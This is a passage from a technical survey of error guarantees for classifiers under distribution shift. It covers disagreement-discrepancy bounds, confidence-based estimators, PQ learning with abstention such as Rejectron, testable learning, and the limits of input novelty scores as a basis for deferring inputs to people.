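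### The theorem

Take n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training h or the critic. If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where ε̂_S and Δ̂ are the values measured on these examples.

The identity and the assumption together give ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′). The square root in the bound accounts for sampling error in estimating the right-hand side. In that estimate, a source example adds 1/n_S if h misclassifies it and subtracts 1/n_S if h and the critic disagree on it, so its contribution lies between −1/n_S and 1/n_S. A target input adds 1/n_T if h and the critic disagree on it and 0 otherwise. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with the widths of these ranges gives the square root.

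Suppose a review site has 1,600 labelled held-out book reviews and 5,500 unlabelled apparel reviews. With δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.063. The corresponding term for the HΔH-divergence, also with about 5,500 unlabelled reviews from each domain, was 9.3. It is larger because the older theorem must hold for every pair of classifiers in H at once, while this one must hold only for a single pair fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data.

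### Training the critic

Counting disagreements gives no signal for gradient descent, so Rosenfeld and Garg minimise a smooth substitute. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the network in use. For each source and target input, record its label and either its last-layer features or its logits (the scores for each class).
2. Train a linear classifier on these numbers. On a source input, its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gives to the label chosen by h. On a target input, its loss is proportional to ln(1 + e^(s − a)), where s is its score for the label chosen by h and a is the average of its scores for the other labels.
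3. Repeat with different starting weights and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add the held-out source error, the discrepancy and the sampling term.

The logits are linear functions of the features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features. The best critic on the features therefore has at least as large a discrepancy as the best critic on the logits. Using the logits can make the error bound smaller, but makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

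### Why unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption

By the identity, the assumption Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′) is the same statement as ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′), which is the bound apart from sampling error. Checking the assumption therefore requires knowing the target error, which the bound is supposed to replace.

One example is the construction in the proof of the 2010 theorem, where two labelling functions, g and g′, fit the source data equally well, but g labels every target input 1 and g′ labels every target input 0. All target inputs lie above 0.9, and the learned threshold is 0.7. The threshold critic that gives the largest discrepancy is the threshold 1, which disagrees with the learned threshold on 30% of source inputs and all target inputs. The discrepancy is therefore 0.7, and the bound is 0.8.

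If g is correct, the target error is 1, Δ(h, y*) is 0.9, and both the assumption and the bound fail. If g′ is correct, the target error is 0, Δ(h, y*) is −0.1, and both hold. The critic and its discrepancy are the same in both cases. If critics could label two separate intervals 1, one of them would agree with g on every input, and the bound would be 1.0, which is safe but vacuous.

Target labels make it possible to test the assumption afterwards. Rosenfeld and Garg did so on shifts with at least 500 target examples, using a strict test with a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. The test confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the shifts with critics on the features and for 25.7% with critics on the logits. The assumption may still hold for the rest.

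They also looked for a way to detect invalid bounds without labels. When they restricted the critic to fewer and fewer dimensions of the features, the bounds eventually became invalid, and the critic took longer to learn to agree with h on the source. A score based on this slowdown was roughly proportional to how far the bound lay above the true error. The score may help choose between versions of the critic, but it would be the same under g and g′.

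### Estimators that use confidence or agreement

Other methods estimate the target error without bounding it. Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and others (2022), uses a network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The method sets a threshold on held-out source data so that the share of examples with confidence below it equals the error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of source examples, and 10% of all source examples have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target inputs then have confidence below 0.7, the estimated target error is 25%.

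This estimate is exact if the share of target predictions that are confident but wrong equals the share that are unconfident but right. The threshold makes these shares equal on the source, and the method assumes they stay equal on the target. If the network becomes confidently wrong on new inputs, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low.

Simpler estimators make stronger or different assumptions. Average confidence estimates the target error as 1 minus the network's mean confidence on target inputs. This is correct if the network is calibrated on the target, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. The difference-of-confidences method adds the fall in mean confidence from source to target to the source error, which assumes that any gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in both domains.

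Baek and others (2022) use several networks instead of one. Miller and colleagues had found that, for many pairs of domains, different models' accuracies on one domain plotted against their accuracies on the other lie on a straight line. Baek and others observed that, when this happens, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. They call this agreement on the line.

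Measuring agreement requires no labels. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 95% of source inputs and 87% of target inputs, and another pair on 85% and 70%. In probit units, the line through these two points has a slope of about 1 and lies about 0.5 below the diagonal. A network with a source accuracy of 90% should then have a target accuracy of about 78%. The method assumes that the lines for agreement and accuracy also coincide in the new domain. If all the networks learned the same wrong rule for the new inputs, they would agree and the estimate would be too high.

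### The test on 11 image data sets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their bound with δ = 0.01 on 11 image datasets, including tissue from other hospitals, satellite photographs from later years and everyday objects drawn in other styles. They trained some networks on source data alone and others with one of four adaptation methods. The table gives the mean absolute difference between predicted and true error, and the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the prediction. They report results for networks with domain-adversarial features separately.

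| Method | Mean difference | Coverage | Mean difference, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.108 | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.109 | 1.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
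| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |

Average thresholded confidence was not designed as a bound, so low coverage alone does not show a fault. An estimator that is too high as often as it is too low covers about half of the cases. This method covered 30%, and in the other 70% it underestimated the error by 8.4 percentage points on average. The underestimates grew as the true error rose. When the bound from the logits failed, it was too low by 0.1 percentage points on average.

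In exchange for this reliability, the bound is typically 15 points above the true error. A classifier that errs on 20% of target inputs might get a bound of about 35%. Part of the excess comes from small target sets. Some contained only 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

Adding a constant to each prediction can also make the estimators more cautious. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the constant on all but one of the data sets and tested it on the remaining one. When they aimed for 95% coverage, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4% coverage, with the same mean difference of 0.150 as the critic. It still underestimated the error by almost 9 points in the cases it missed. This correction also requires target labels from other shifts, which the critic does not need.

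The comparison covers ten years of image benchmarks and moderately sized networks, and it does not include the agreement-on-the-line method. The coverage of 98.9% agrees with the promised 99%, but it was measured only on these shifts. For a new shift, the guarantee depends on the assumption.

### Features trained to hide the domain

The bound was least reliable after domain-adversarial training, which makes the source and target features hard to tell apart. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier. One answers "source" where the critic agrees with h and "target" where it disagrees. With equal numbers of inputs from both domains, this rule is right with probability

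½ × (1 − ε_S(h, h′)) + ½ × ε_T(h, h′) = (1 + Δ(h, h′))/2

So if no domain classifier of this kind does better than 55%, no critic has a discrepancy above 0.10. Training the features to make domain classifiers less accurate therefore also limits the critic's discrepancy. It does not limit Δ(h, y*) in the same way, because the true labels may not be a function of the features.

In the example with two intervals mapped onto one, the source and target features have the same distribution. Every critic on the features then disagrees with h equally often in both domains, so the largest discrepancy is 0. The source error is also 0, so the bound is 0, even though the classifier is wrong on every target input.

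Coverage with critics on the logits fell to 75% for this reason. It stayed at 100% with critics on the full features, probably because the training hides the domain only partly and a richer class of critics can find the remaining differences. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the weakness before running the test because they could tell from the assumption where the method was likely to fail. This is harder to do with estimators whose conditions are harder to state.

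### Less conservative critics

Mishra and Liu tried to reduce the 15-point excess. They point out that the critic's two training goals conflict where the domains overlap. If a kind of review is equally common in both domains, disagreeing with h on it adds equally to the source and target terms, so the discrepancy does not change. The training loss still pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with h on such reviews. In 4,000 artificial data sets, critics trained with this loss agreed less with h on the source as the overlap grew.

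Their remedy is to multiply the disagreement loss on each target input by a domain classifier's estimate of the probability that the input comes from the target. The bound then counts only disagreement outside the region where source and target overlap. This also requires assuming that h's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of all target inputs than of all source inputs.

The book and kitchen reviews show how that can fail. Defect reviews make up 5% of book reviews and 50% of kitchen reviews, and the classifier errs far more often on them than on other reviews. If both defect reviews and the others count as overlap, no disagreement remains outside the overlap and the bound equals the source error, 6.75%, while the target error is 22.5%. The trained version is less extreme. A good domain classifier gives a defect review a 0.91 probability of being a kitchen review, so most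 of the critic's training incentive to disagree on defect reviews remains.

With critics on the logits, the mean difference for networks without domain-adversarial features fell from 0.153 to 0.119, and coverage from 98.9% to 93.4%. Mishra and Liu describe the bound as still reliable. Its coverage is much better than that of the confidence estimators, but below the 99% that the theorem guarantees if its assumptions hold. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

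### The loss that trains the critic

A lower discrepancy makes the bound look tighter, but the argument for the bound assumes that the critic is close to the worst one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training finds such a critic. A smooth loss is Bayes consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, also maximises the true discrepancy. The paper proves that the 2023 loss, which Mishra and Liu's method also uses, is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

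Suppose inputs of one kind make up 6% of the source and 10% of the target. A critic that disagrees with h on all of them raises the discrepancy by 4 points, so the worst critic does so. With K classes, however, disagreement lowers the 2023 loss only if the source share is less than K/(2K − 2) times the target share. For ten classes this factor is 0.556, but the source share here is 0.6 times the target share, so the critic with the lowest loss agrees with h and misses the 4 points. For two classes the factor is 1 and the problem disappears.

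Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on target inputs with −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the label chosen by h. Combined with the source loss −ln p, this loss is lowest at p = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.10) = 0.375. With two classes, the critic then predicts the other label, as it should. Zhang and colleagues had already used the same target loss to train the second classifier in their 2019 method, with more weight on the source loss.

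Marchant and colleagues state that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the loss does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining 0.625 among the other labels. With ten classes and an even split, each of the other nine gets 0.069, so the label chosen by h still has the highest probability. That critic has the lowest possible loss but still misses the 4 points. For more than two classes, the result seems to need a further condition, such as that the critic puts most of the remaining probability on one label.

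The case for the new loss therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Marchant and colleagues repeated the test of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of shift and network, and the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. The resulting bounds are higher, and their failure rate was closer to δ for most values of δ. For small δ, the bounds from both losses still failed at a rate above δ. The 130 cases include networks with domain-adversarial features, which may explain some of the excess failures.

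They also altered up to half of the target images to make the gap between the bound and the true error as large as possible. Of the three losses they compared, the new one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without altered images and in all cases when half were altered. Such attacks undermine the argument that nobody chose the target data to make the classifier fail, and Marchant and colleagues warn that the assumption behind the bound may not hold under these attacks, however well the critic is trained.

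## 2020 to 2026: guarantees for a learner that may decline to answer

The 2010 impossibility proofs apply to learners that must label every target input. Where the source data gives no evidence about the right label, such a learner has to guess, and the proofs use labels for which the guess is often wrong. A learner that may abstain can pass those inputs to someone else, such as a radiologist if the inputs are medical scans.

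A learner can avoid all errors by declining every input, so a useful guarantee limits both how often the learner is wrong and how often it declines. The impossibility theorems still apply to a learner that never declines.

### An inequality for the accepted inputs

Let A be the set of inputs that the learner accepts, a the share of target inputs that fall in A, and B the largest importance weight in A. Under covariate shift,

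target error among accepted inputs ≤ B × ε_S(h) / a

The derivation restricts the importance-weighting identity to A:

1. The probability that a target input lies in A and h mislabels it is the sum of D_T(x) |h(x) − f_T(x)| over all x in A.
2. Under covariate shift f_T equals f_S, and in A the density D_T(x) is at most B × D_S(x). The sum is therefore at most B times the sum of D_S(x) |h(x) − f_S(x)| over A.
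3. This last sum counts only the source errors inside A, so it is at most ε_S(h).
4. Dividing by a gives the error rate among accepted inputs.

With a source error of 0.01, weights of at most 5 and 80% of target inputs accepted, the bound is 5 × 0.01/0.8 = 0.0625.

In the example with defect reviews, the classifier errs on 22.5% of kitchen reviews. If it declines every review that describes a defect, it answers half of the kitchen reviews, each with a weight of 0.53. The source error is 0.0675, so the bound on the error for the accepted reviews is 0.53 × 0.0675/0.5, or about 0.071. The true error is 0.05.

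Step 2 fails if the labelling rule changes. The bound then needs an extra term, the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the accepted target inputs. If the rule reverses on a tenth of them, the bound rises from 0.0625 to 0.1625. This change can't be detected from the weights, the accepted share or the source error, because they all stay the same.

Capping the weight also makes the learner decline inputs it could label correctly. When the source inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and the target inputs in the rest of [0, 1], no target input has a finite weight, so the learner has to decline them all. Yet if the true threshold is 0.5, a learned threshold of 0.51 labels every target input correctly.

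### Rejecting inputs on which fitting classifiers disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave a guarantee that holds for any pair of input distributions and does not use importance weights. Their learner receives n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, and returns a classifier h and a set A of inputs on which to use it. They call the task PQ learning, after their letters for the source (P) and the target (Q). It limits two rates:

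- the source rejection rate, which is the probability that a source input falls outside A;
- the target error rate, which is the probability that a target input falls inside A and h mislabels it.

The guarantee counts rejections on the source, even though the user cares about the target, because no learner can promise few rejections on the target in general. The two distributions may be very different, as *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the target rejection rate exceeds the source rejection rate by at most half the L1 distance between the distributions. They also show that few rejections fall where the domains overlap well. If the learner rejects 1% of source inputs, then at most 5% of target inputs are both rejected and of weight 5 or less.

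The target error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all target inputs, including the rejected ones. A learner with a target error rate of 0.05 that answers only a tenth of the target inputs may be wrong on half of its answers.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose the classifier h in H with the fewest errors on the labelled source examples.
2. Among the classifiers in H that agree with h on every source example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most target inputs still accepted.
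3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target sample, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Step 2 resembles training the critic in the 2023 disagreement-discrepancy bound. That bound adds the disagreement to the estimated error, whereas Rejectron rejects the inputs where the disagreement occurs.

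The guarantee assumes that one function f in H gives the correct label of every input in both domains. Then h makes no errors on the source sample, so f agrees with h on all of it. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target sample inside A, f would qualify as c in step 3, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects an example from its own source sample, so if H has a finite VC dimension, it probably rejects few new source inputs.

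For VC dimension d, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the target error rate is at most 2ε* and the source rejection rate at most ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and the algorithm runs with ε = ε*. For threshold classifiers (d = 1), 100,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, ε* is 0.032. The learner then mislabels at most 6.3% of target inputs and rejects at most 3.2% of source inputs. For the linear review classifier with d = 1,601, bringing ε* down to 0.05 takes about 98 million reviews from each domain.

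In ordinary learning with a perfect classifier in H, the error falls roughly as d/n. Here it falls only as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs. Cutting both the error and rejection rates to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples.

Label noise weakens the guarantees. Suppose the best single classifier has an error of at most η in each domain. No learner can then guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

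### How this differs from a novelty score

Rejectron searches for another classifier in H that fits the source labels equally well but gives different answers on many target inputs. A novelty score, by contrast, does not depend on the classifier's answers.

Rejectron and a score based on distance from the training inputs can disagree about very unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the source inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and the target inputs lie outside that range. All threshold classifiers that fit a source sample containing both labels make the same predictions on the target, so Rejectron accepts all of it. The distance score would flag most of it.

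They can also disagree about familiar inputs. Suppose the source covers [0, 1], the training examples nearest to the boundary are at 0.49 and 0.53, and the learned threshold is 0.52. An input at 0.51 looks ordinary because it is only 0.02 from a training example. But if all the target inputs lie at 0.51, a threshold of 0.50 fits the source sample and disagrees with h on all of them, so Rejectron rejects them. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans with signs of COVID-19, which may look normal individually but suspicious as a group. Rejectron can react to such a group because it sees the target inputs before it chooses A. The guarantee for a given test set holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the inputs.

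Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant, URejectron, that does not use the labels. It searches for two classifiers in H that agree on the source inputs and disagree on the target inputs. In the example with source inputs in [0.4, 0.6], thresholds at 0 and 0.4 agree on the whole source and disagree on every target input below 0.4. Thresholds at 0.6 and 1 do the same above 0.6. The variant therefore rejects the entire target, much as a novelty score would. The source labels would rule out these thresholds.

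Whether Rejectron keeps unfamiliar inputs depends on how much the training labels narrow down H. A linear classifier on 1,600 word counts has 1,601 parameters, so after 1,600 training reviews there is still at least one direction in which the parameters can change without changing the score of any training review. A large enough change in that direction, or the opposite one, reverses the label of any new review whose score it affects. Rejectron would then reject nearly all such reviews, from the source domain as well as the target.

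The experiments in *Beyond Perturbations* do not test this difference. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and used two target sets, each half lower-case. In one set the other half was capitals, and in the other it was near-copies of a few images that the classifier had got wrong. They ran one round of URejectron in its simplest form, a domain classifier with a cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, it rejected few source inputs and left few errors among the accepted inputs. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only source data to learn when to abstain, did very well on the capitals but erred on the repeated images. The results support using unlabelled target inputs, but they come from a domain classifier, which is close to a novelty score.

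Commercial systems that classify gender from a face are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned people, probably because their training data were mostly light-skinned faces. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning for this task, because concentrating rejections on one group also does harm. They prefer collecting more varied data.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole target sample

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, which is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can deliver in reasonable time. Their learner makes one decision about the whole target sample. It either rejects the sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ each, two conditions must hold:

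- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε. This version assumes λ = 0, meaning that some classifier in H is right on both domains. Otherwise the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- Completeness: if the two input distributions are equal, the learner accepts.

The second condition stops the learner from rejecting everything. When the distributions differ, the learner may reject even if its classifier would have done well. Testing whether the distributions are equal takes a number of samples exponential in the number of input features, so Klivans and colleagues test only the differences that could matter to classifiers in H.

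One of their methods uses the region of disagreement. The learner finds a classifier close to the true rule, marks the inputs on which the classifiers near it disagree, and accepts if few target inputs fall there. For example, if the source examples place a threshold between 0.499 and 0.501, the learner only has to count the target inputs in that interval. If the interval contains 0.1% of them, any threshold in it is wrong on at most about 0.1% of the target.

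The other method compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as the average of x₁x₂ or of x₁². The learner computes all moments up to degree k on the target sample and rejects if any differs noticeably from its source value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

Matching moments are enough if every rule f in H lies between two polynomials of degree k whose average squared gap is small on the source. The squared difference of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is therefore small on the target too. For the same reason, the fitted polynomial stays close to the lower polynomial on the target. Since f lies between the lower and upper polynomials, the fitted polynomial is also close to f there, even though the learner has seen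 no target labels.

These methods assume that the source inputs follow a known, simple distribution but assume nothing about the target inputs. The table gives the running time for some classes, where N is the number of input features.

| Class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian), standardised | Polynomial in N and 1/ε |
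| Linear, λ = 0 | Standard Gaussian | N^O(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, any λ | Standard Gaussian or random ±1 values | N^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random ±1 values | N^O(log(s/ε)) |

The symbols O and Õ hide constants, and Õ also hides logarithms, so the table shows how running time grows but not actual running times. Some classes have no efficient tests. For convex sets, and for rules where raising a feature can change the label in only one direction, the learner needs at least 2^(0.04N) source or target examples once N is large. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion.

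Klivans and colleagues also prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. In the earlier example of reversed labels, the two input distributions are equal, so completeness requires the learner to accept. A classifier that is nearly perfect on the source is then wrong on nearly every target input. Since λ is 1, the guarantee still holds but is useless. The moment method's guarantee multiplies λ by 32, so with λ = 0.02 the upper bound on the error is 0.64 plus ε.

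### Testing the discrepancy of one classifier

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) restated these tests in terms of the disparity discrepancy of the learned classifier h, with h′ ranging only over a set of classifiers near h. If the true rule belongs to the set and the discrepancy is at most ε, the target error is at most the source error plus ε. The learner can train h with any standard method and then run a test that accepts only if the discrepancy is small. A smaller set makes the test easier, but training must then bring h closer to the true rule.

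When the set is all of H, the test compares the ordinary moments and the Chow parameters (averages of h(x) times a product of features) between the two domains. It needs only a small average gap between the two surrounding polynomials, whereas the earlier method needed a small average squared gap. The error limit also improves from 32λ to roughly λ plus the source error of h, which is about 0.04 when both are 0.02.

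For classifiers that combine several linear boundaries, with Gaussian source inputs, the test checks only whether too many target inputs lie near the learned boundaries. It therefore accepts many target distributions that differ greatly from the source, including some with several separate clusters. This is much closer to what a user wants than a test that is only required to accept targets distributed identically to the source. Training and testing are also separate, so a hospital could run the test on its own scans with a classifier that another organisation trained.

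### Tolerance to small shifts

A test based on matching moments can reject because of a few extreme inputs. For a standard Gaussian feature, the average of x⁴ is 3. If one input in 10,000 has the value 20 instead, the average rises to about 19, although the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set differ by at most 0.0001.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaced matching with a one-sided condition. For every low-degree polynomial p, the target average of p(x)² may exceed the source average only by a bounded factor. If some p violates the condition, the algorithm rejects the inputs where p(x)² is very large and checks again. Nearly all the rejected inputs come from the part of the target that differs from the source.

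The procedure gives both kinds of guarantee. Learners that accept or reject whole samples now accept when the domains differ by an amount on the order of ε. Learners that reject single inputs became efficient for linear classifiers and decision trees, again for simple source distributions. Goel and colleagues point out that the share of target inputs declined is at most ε plus half the L1 distance, so the learner declines few inputs when the shift is small.

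### Results from 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that judging a whole sample, though it looks easier, is as hard as judging each input, up to polynomial factors, when the source distribution can be anything. They convert a learner that judges whole samples into one that judges single inputs.

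If the first learner accepts the target sample, the new learner answers everywhere. If the first learner tends to reject, it can tell m target inputs from m source inputs. When the source inputs are replaced with target inputs one at a time, the probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.01 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.01/m or more. This gives a way to tell a single source input from a single target input slightly better than chance. The new learner uses many such weak signals to divide the inputs into regions. It declines to answer in regions that contain almost only target inputs and answers in the others, using the first learner's classifier wherever that learner accepts.

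This result implies that judging whole samples is probably intractable for linear classifiers when the source distribution is arbitrary, because rejecting single inputs is already believed to be. The efficient algorithms of 2023 and 2024 therefore need to assume a simple source distribution or replace that assumption with something else. Klivans, Patel and colleagues replace it with labels. They show that a learner can handle linear classifiers efficiently for any source distribution if it may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

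*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the weaker polynomial condition of 2024 to learners that can reject individual inputs. Its algorithm removes target inputs until every non-negative low-degree polynomial has a target average at most about R times its source average. The algorithm applies this condition separately to the inputs that h labels 1 and those it labels 0. The target error on the remaining inputs is then at most about R × (λ + source error of h). This bound has the same form as the inequality for accepted inputs, with R in place of the largest weight B, but the learner never has to estimate a density.

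For a limit η on the source rejection rate, they guarantee a target error rate of at most

λ_T + (λ_S + lowest source error in H)/η + ε

where λ_S and λ_T are the source and target parts of λ. If λ_S, λ_T and the lowest source error are all 0.01, the limit is 0.21 plus ε when the learner may reject 10% of source inputs, and 0.11 plus ε when it may reject 20%. A little label noise thus still costs many rejections or a weak guarantee.

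The faster running times apply mainly to rules made of many alternatives, such as "positive if the review contains these words, or those words". For s alternatives and random ±1 inputs, the exponent falls from about √s to about (log s)². With natural logarithms, these are 100 and 85 at s = 10,000, so the gain is large only for much longer rules.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The system abstains by handing control back to the expert.

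### The assumption behind each guarantee

All these guarantees combine a check on the inputs with an assumption about the labels.

| Guarantee | What the learner checks | What it assumes about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality for accepted inputs | Importance weights are at most B | The labelling rule is the same in both domains |
| Rejectron (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Fitting classifiers rarely disagree on accepted target inputs | One function in H labels both domains |
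| Tests on whole samples | Moments, or the region near the boundary | λ is zero or small |
| Iterative Chow Filtering | Target averages are at most R times source averages | λ is small compared with the rejection rate η |

A learner that may decline to answer can avoid errors in the setting of Theorem 1 of 2010, where λ is small and the two domains share no inputs. The rules g and g′ from the theorem's proof agree on all source data and disagree on every target input. If H contains both, Rejectron finds the disagreement and rejects the entire target. It then makes no errors on the target because it answers nothing, which the guarantee allows because the domains are as far apart as possible.

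Abstaining does not help when the divergence is small but λ is uncontrolled, which is the case Theorem 2 concerns. In its example with twelve alternating points, every source point has the label 0, and under g every target point has the label 1. The thresholds that fit the source disagree only on the first target point, so Rejectron rejects that point, answers on the other five and gets all five wrong. This violates the assumption that some threshold is right on both domains. But the learner cannot tell this case from g′, where the assumption holds and all five answers are right, because it receives exactly the same data.

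## What the theory implies for input novelty as a sign of competence

A novelty detector flags every input whose novelty score is above a cut-off. Suppose it flags 1% of source inputs and, once the classifier is in use, 30% of target inputs. The probability of being flagged then differs by 0.29 between the domains. Half the L1 distance is the largest such difference over all sets of inputs, so it is at least 0.29. If some classifier in H labels exactly the flagged inputs as positive, half the H-divergence is also at least 0.29. The detector then gives a lower limit on the divergence term of the bound, as a domain classifier does.

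A novelty score computed from the inputs alone does not depend on the other two terms of the bound, the source error and λ. For example, the distance from an input to its nearest training example stays the same if a classifier with a source error of 2% is replaced by one with a source error of 40%. Scores computed from a network's internal features do change with the network, but they use no target labels, so they are the same under the two labelling functions g and g′ of the 2010 proofs and give no information about λ.

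### One input or many

The bounds limit the average error over a whole domain, whereas people use a novelty score to judge one input at a time. If a single input is treated as its own target domain, the bound becomes vacuous. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], H is the set of threshold classifiers, and the target domain contains only the input 0.3. Thresholds just below and just above 0.3 disagree on that input and on almost no source inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1. The same is true of every other input, whether it lies in the middle of the training data or far outside it.

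The disparity discrepancy, which keeps the learned classifier fixed, is smaller but does not rank inputs by novelty. For a learned threshold of 0.52, it is 0.99 at the input 0.51, 0.78 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 1.5. The input 1.5 is the most unfamiliar of the three, since it lies outside the source's range, but its label is the best supported. Any threshold that reverses this label also changes the labels of at least 48% of source inputs, while reversing the label at 0.51 can change as little as 1%.

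Tests that compare two samples have the same limit. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting that a distribution has changed, and they note that their approach cannot decide whether a given input is out of distribution.

### The case for deferring novel inputs

There is still a good argument for novelty scores. Source data alone cannot determine a classifier's error in regions where the source domain has no inputs. If 300 of 1,000 target inputs are novel in this strict sense, and the classifier errs on 2% of familiar inputs, it makes about 14 errors on the 700 familiar inputs and anywhere from 0 to 300 on the novel ones. Deferring all the novel inputs to a person replaces that unknown number of errors with a known workload of 300 inputs.

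The novelty score is also available immediately because it requires no labels. A system can use the score to withhold an answer before anyone acts on it, whereas the true label of a medical scan may arrive months later. A needless flag takes up a reviewer's time, but this is safer than a wrong answer that may keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

The argument for deferring on novel inputs holds fully when an input's class is not among the classifier's labels. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is wrong about every frog, so it avoids an error each time it defers on one.

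### What deferral buys

In other cases the benefit depends on how often the classifier is wrong on novel inputs, which the score does not measure. Novel inputs can be easy, as the Caltech photographs were, and the threshold classifier trained on inputs in [0.4, 0.6] made no errors outside that range. A classifier can also be wrong on familiar-looking inputs, because the right answer for them may have changed.

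The table works this out for the 1,000 inputs, assuming that the person who receives a deferred input always answers correctly.

| Situation | Errors without deferral | Errors prevented | Needless deferrals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs come from classes the classifier cannot name | 314 | 300 | 0 | 14 |
| Error on novel inputs is 10% | 44 | 30 | 270 | 14 |
| Error on novel inputs is 2% | 20 | 6 | 294 | 14 |
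| Error on novel inputs is 10%, and the right answer has changed for a tenth of the familiar ones | 111 | 30 | 270 | 81 |

The detector flags the same 300 inputs in every row. In the second row, ten deferrals prevent one error, so deferring the flagged inputs is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as a deferral. In the third row, it takes 50 deferrals to prevent one error, so deferring all 300 prevents 6. Deferring 300 inputs at random would prevent just as many on average, because the classifier errs equally often on familiar inputs. Anyone who considers a wrong answer more than 50 times as bad as a deferral should therefore defer the familiar inputs too.

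The last row shows that deferring on novel inputs doesn't catch errors on familiar ones. The correct answer has changed for 70 familiar inputs, and the classifier is now wrong on the roughly 69 of them it used to get right. With about 13 errors on the other 630, about 81 errors remain after deferral instead of 14, and none of these inputs looks unusual.

### What out-of-distribution detectors are for

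Detecting novel inputs is called out-of-distribution detection, and some researchers have questioned its aim. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor attached to a classifier should catch the classifier's errors, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. They call an input "out of model scope" if the classifier gets it wrong, so the same input can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another.

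One of their objections is that nobody can say where a distribution ends. They brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing amounts. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four right answers for every wrong one at the first level of brightening. They suggest calling a set of images out of distribution when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a fixed limit. That definition is clear, but it applies to sets rather than single images, and using it requires labels.

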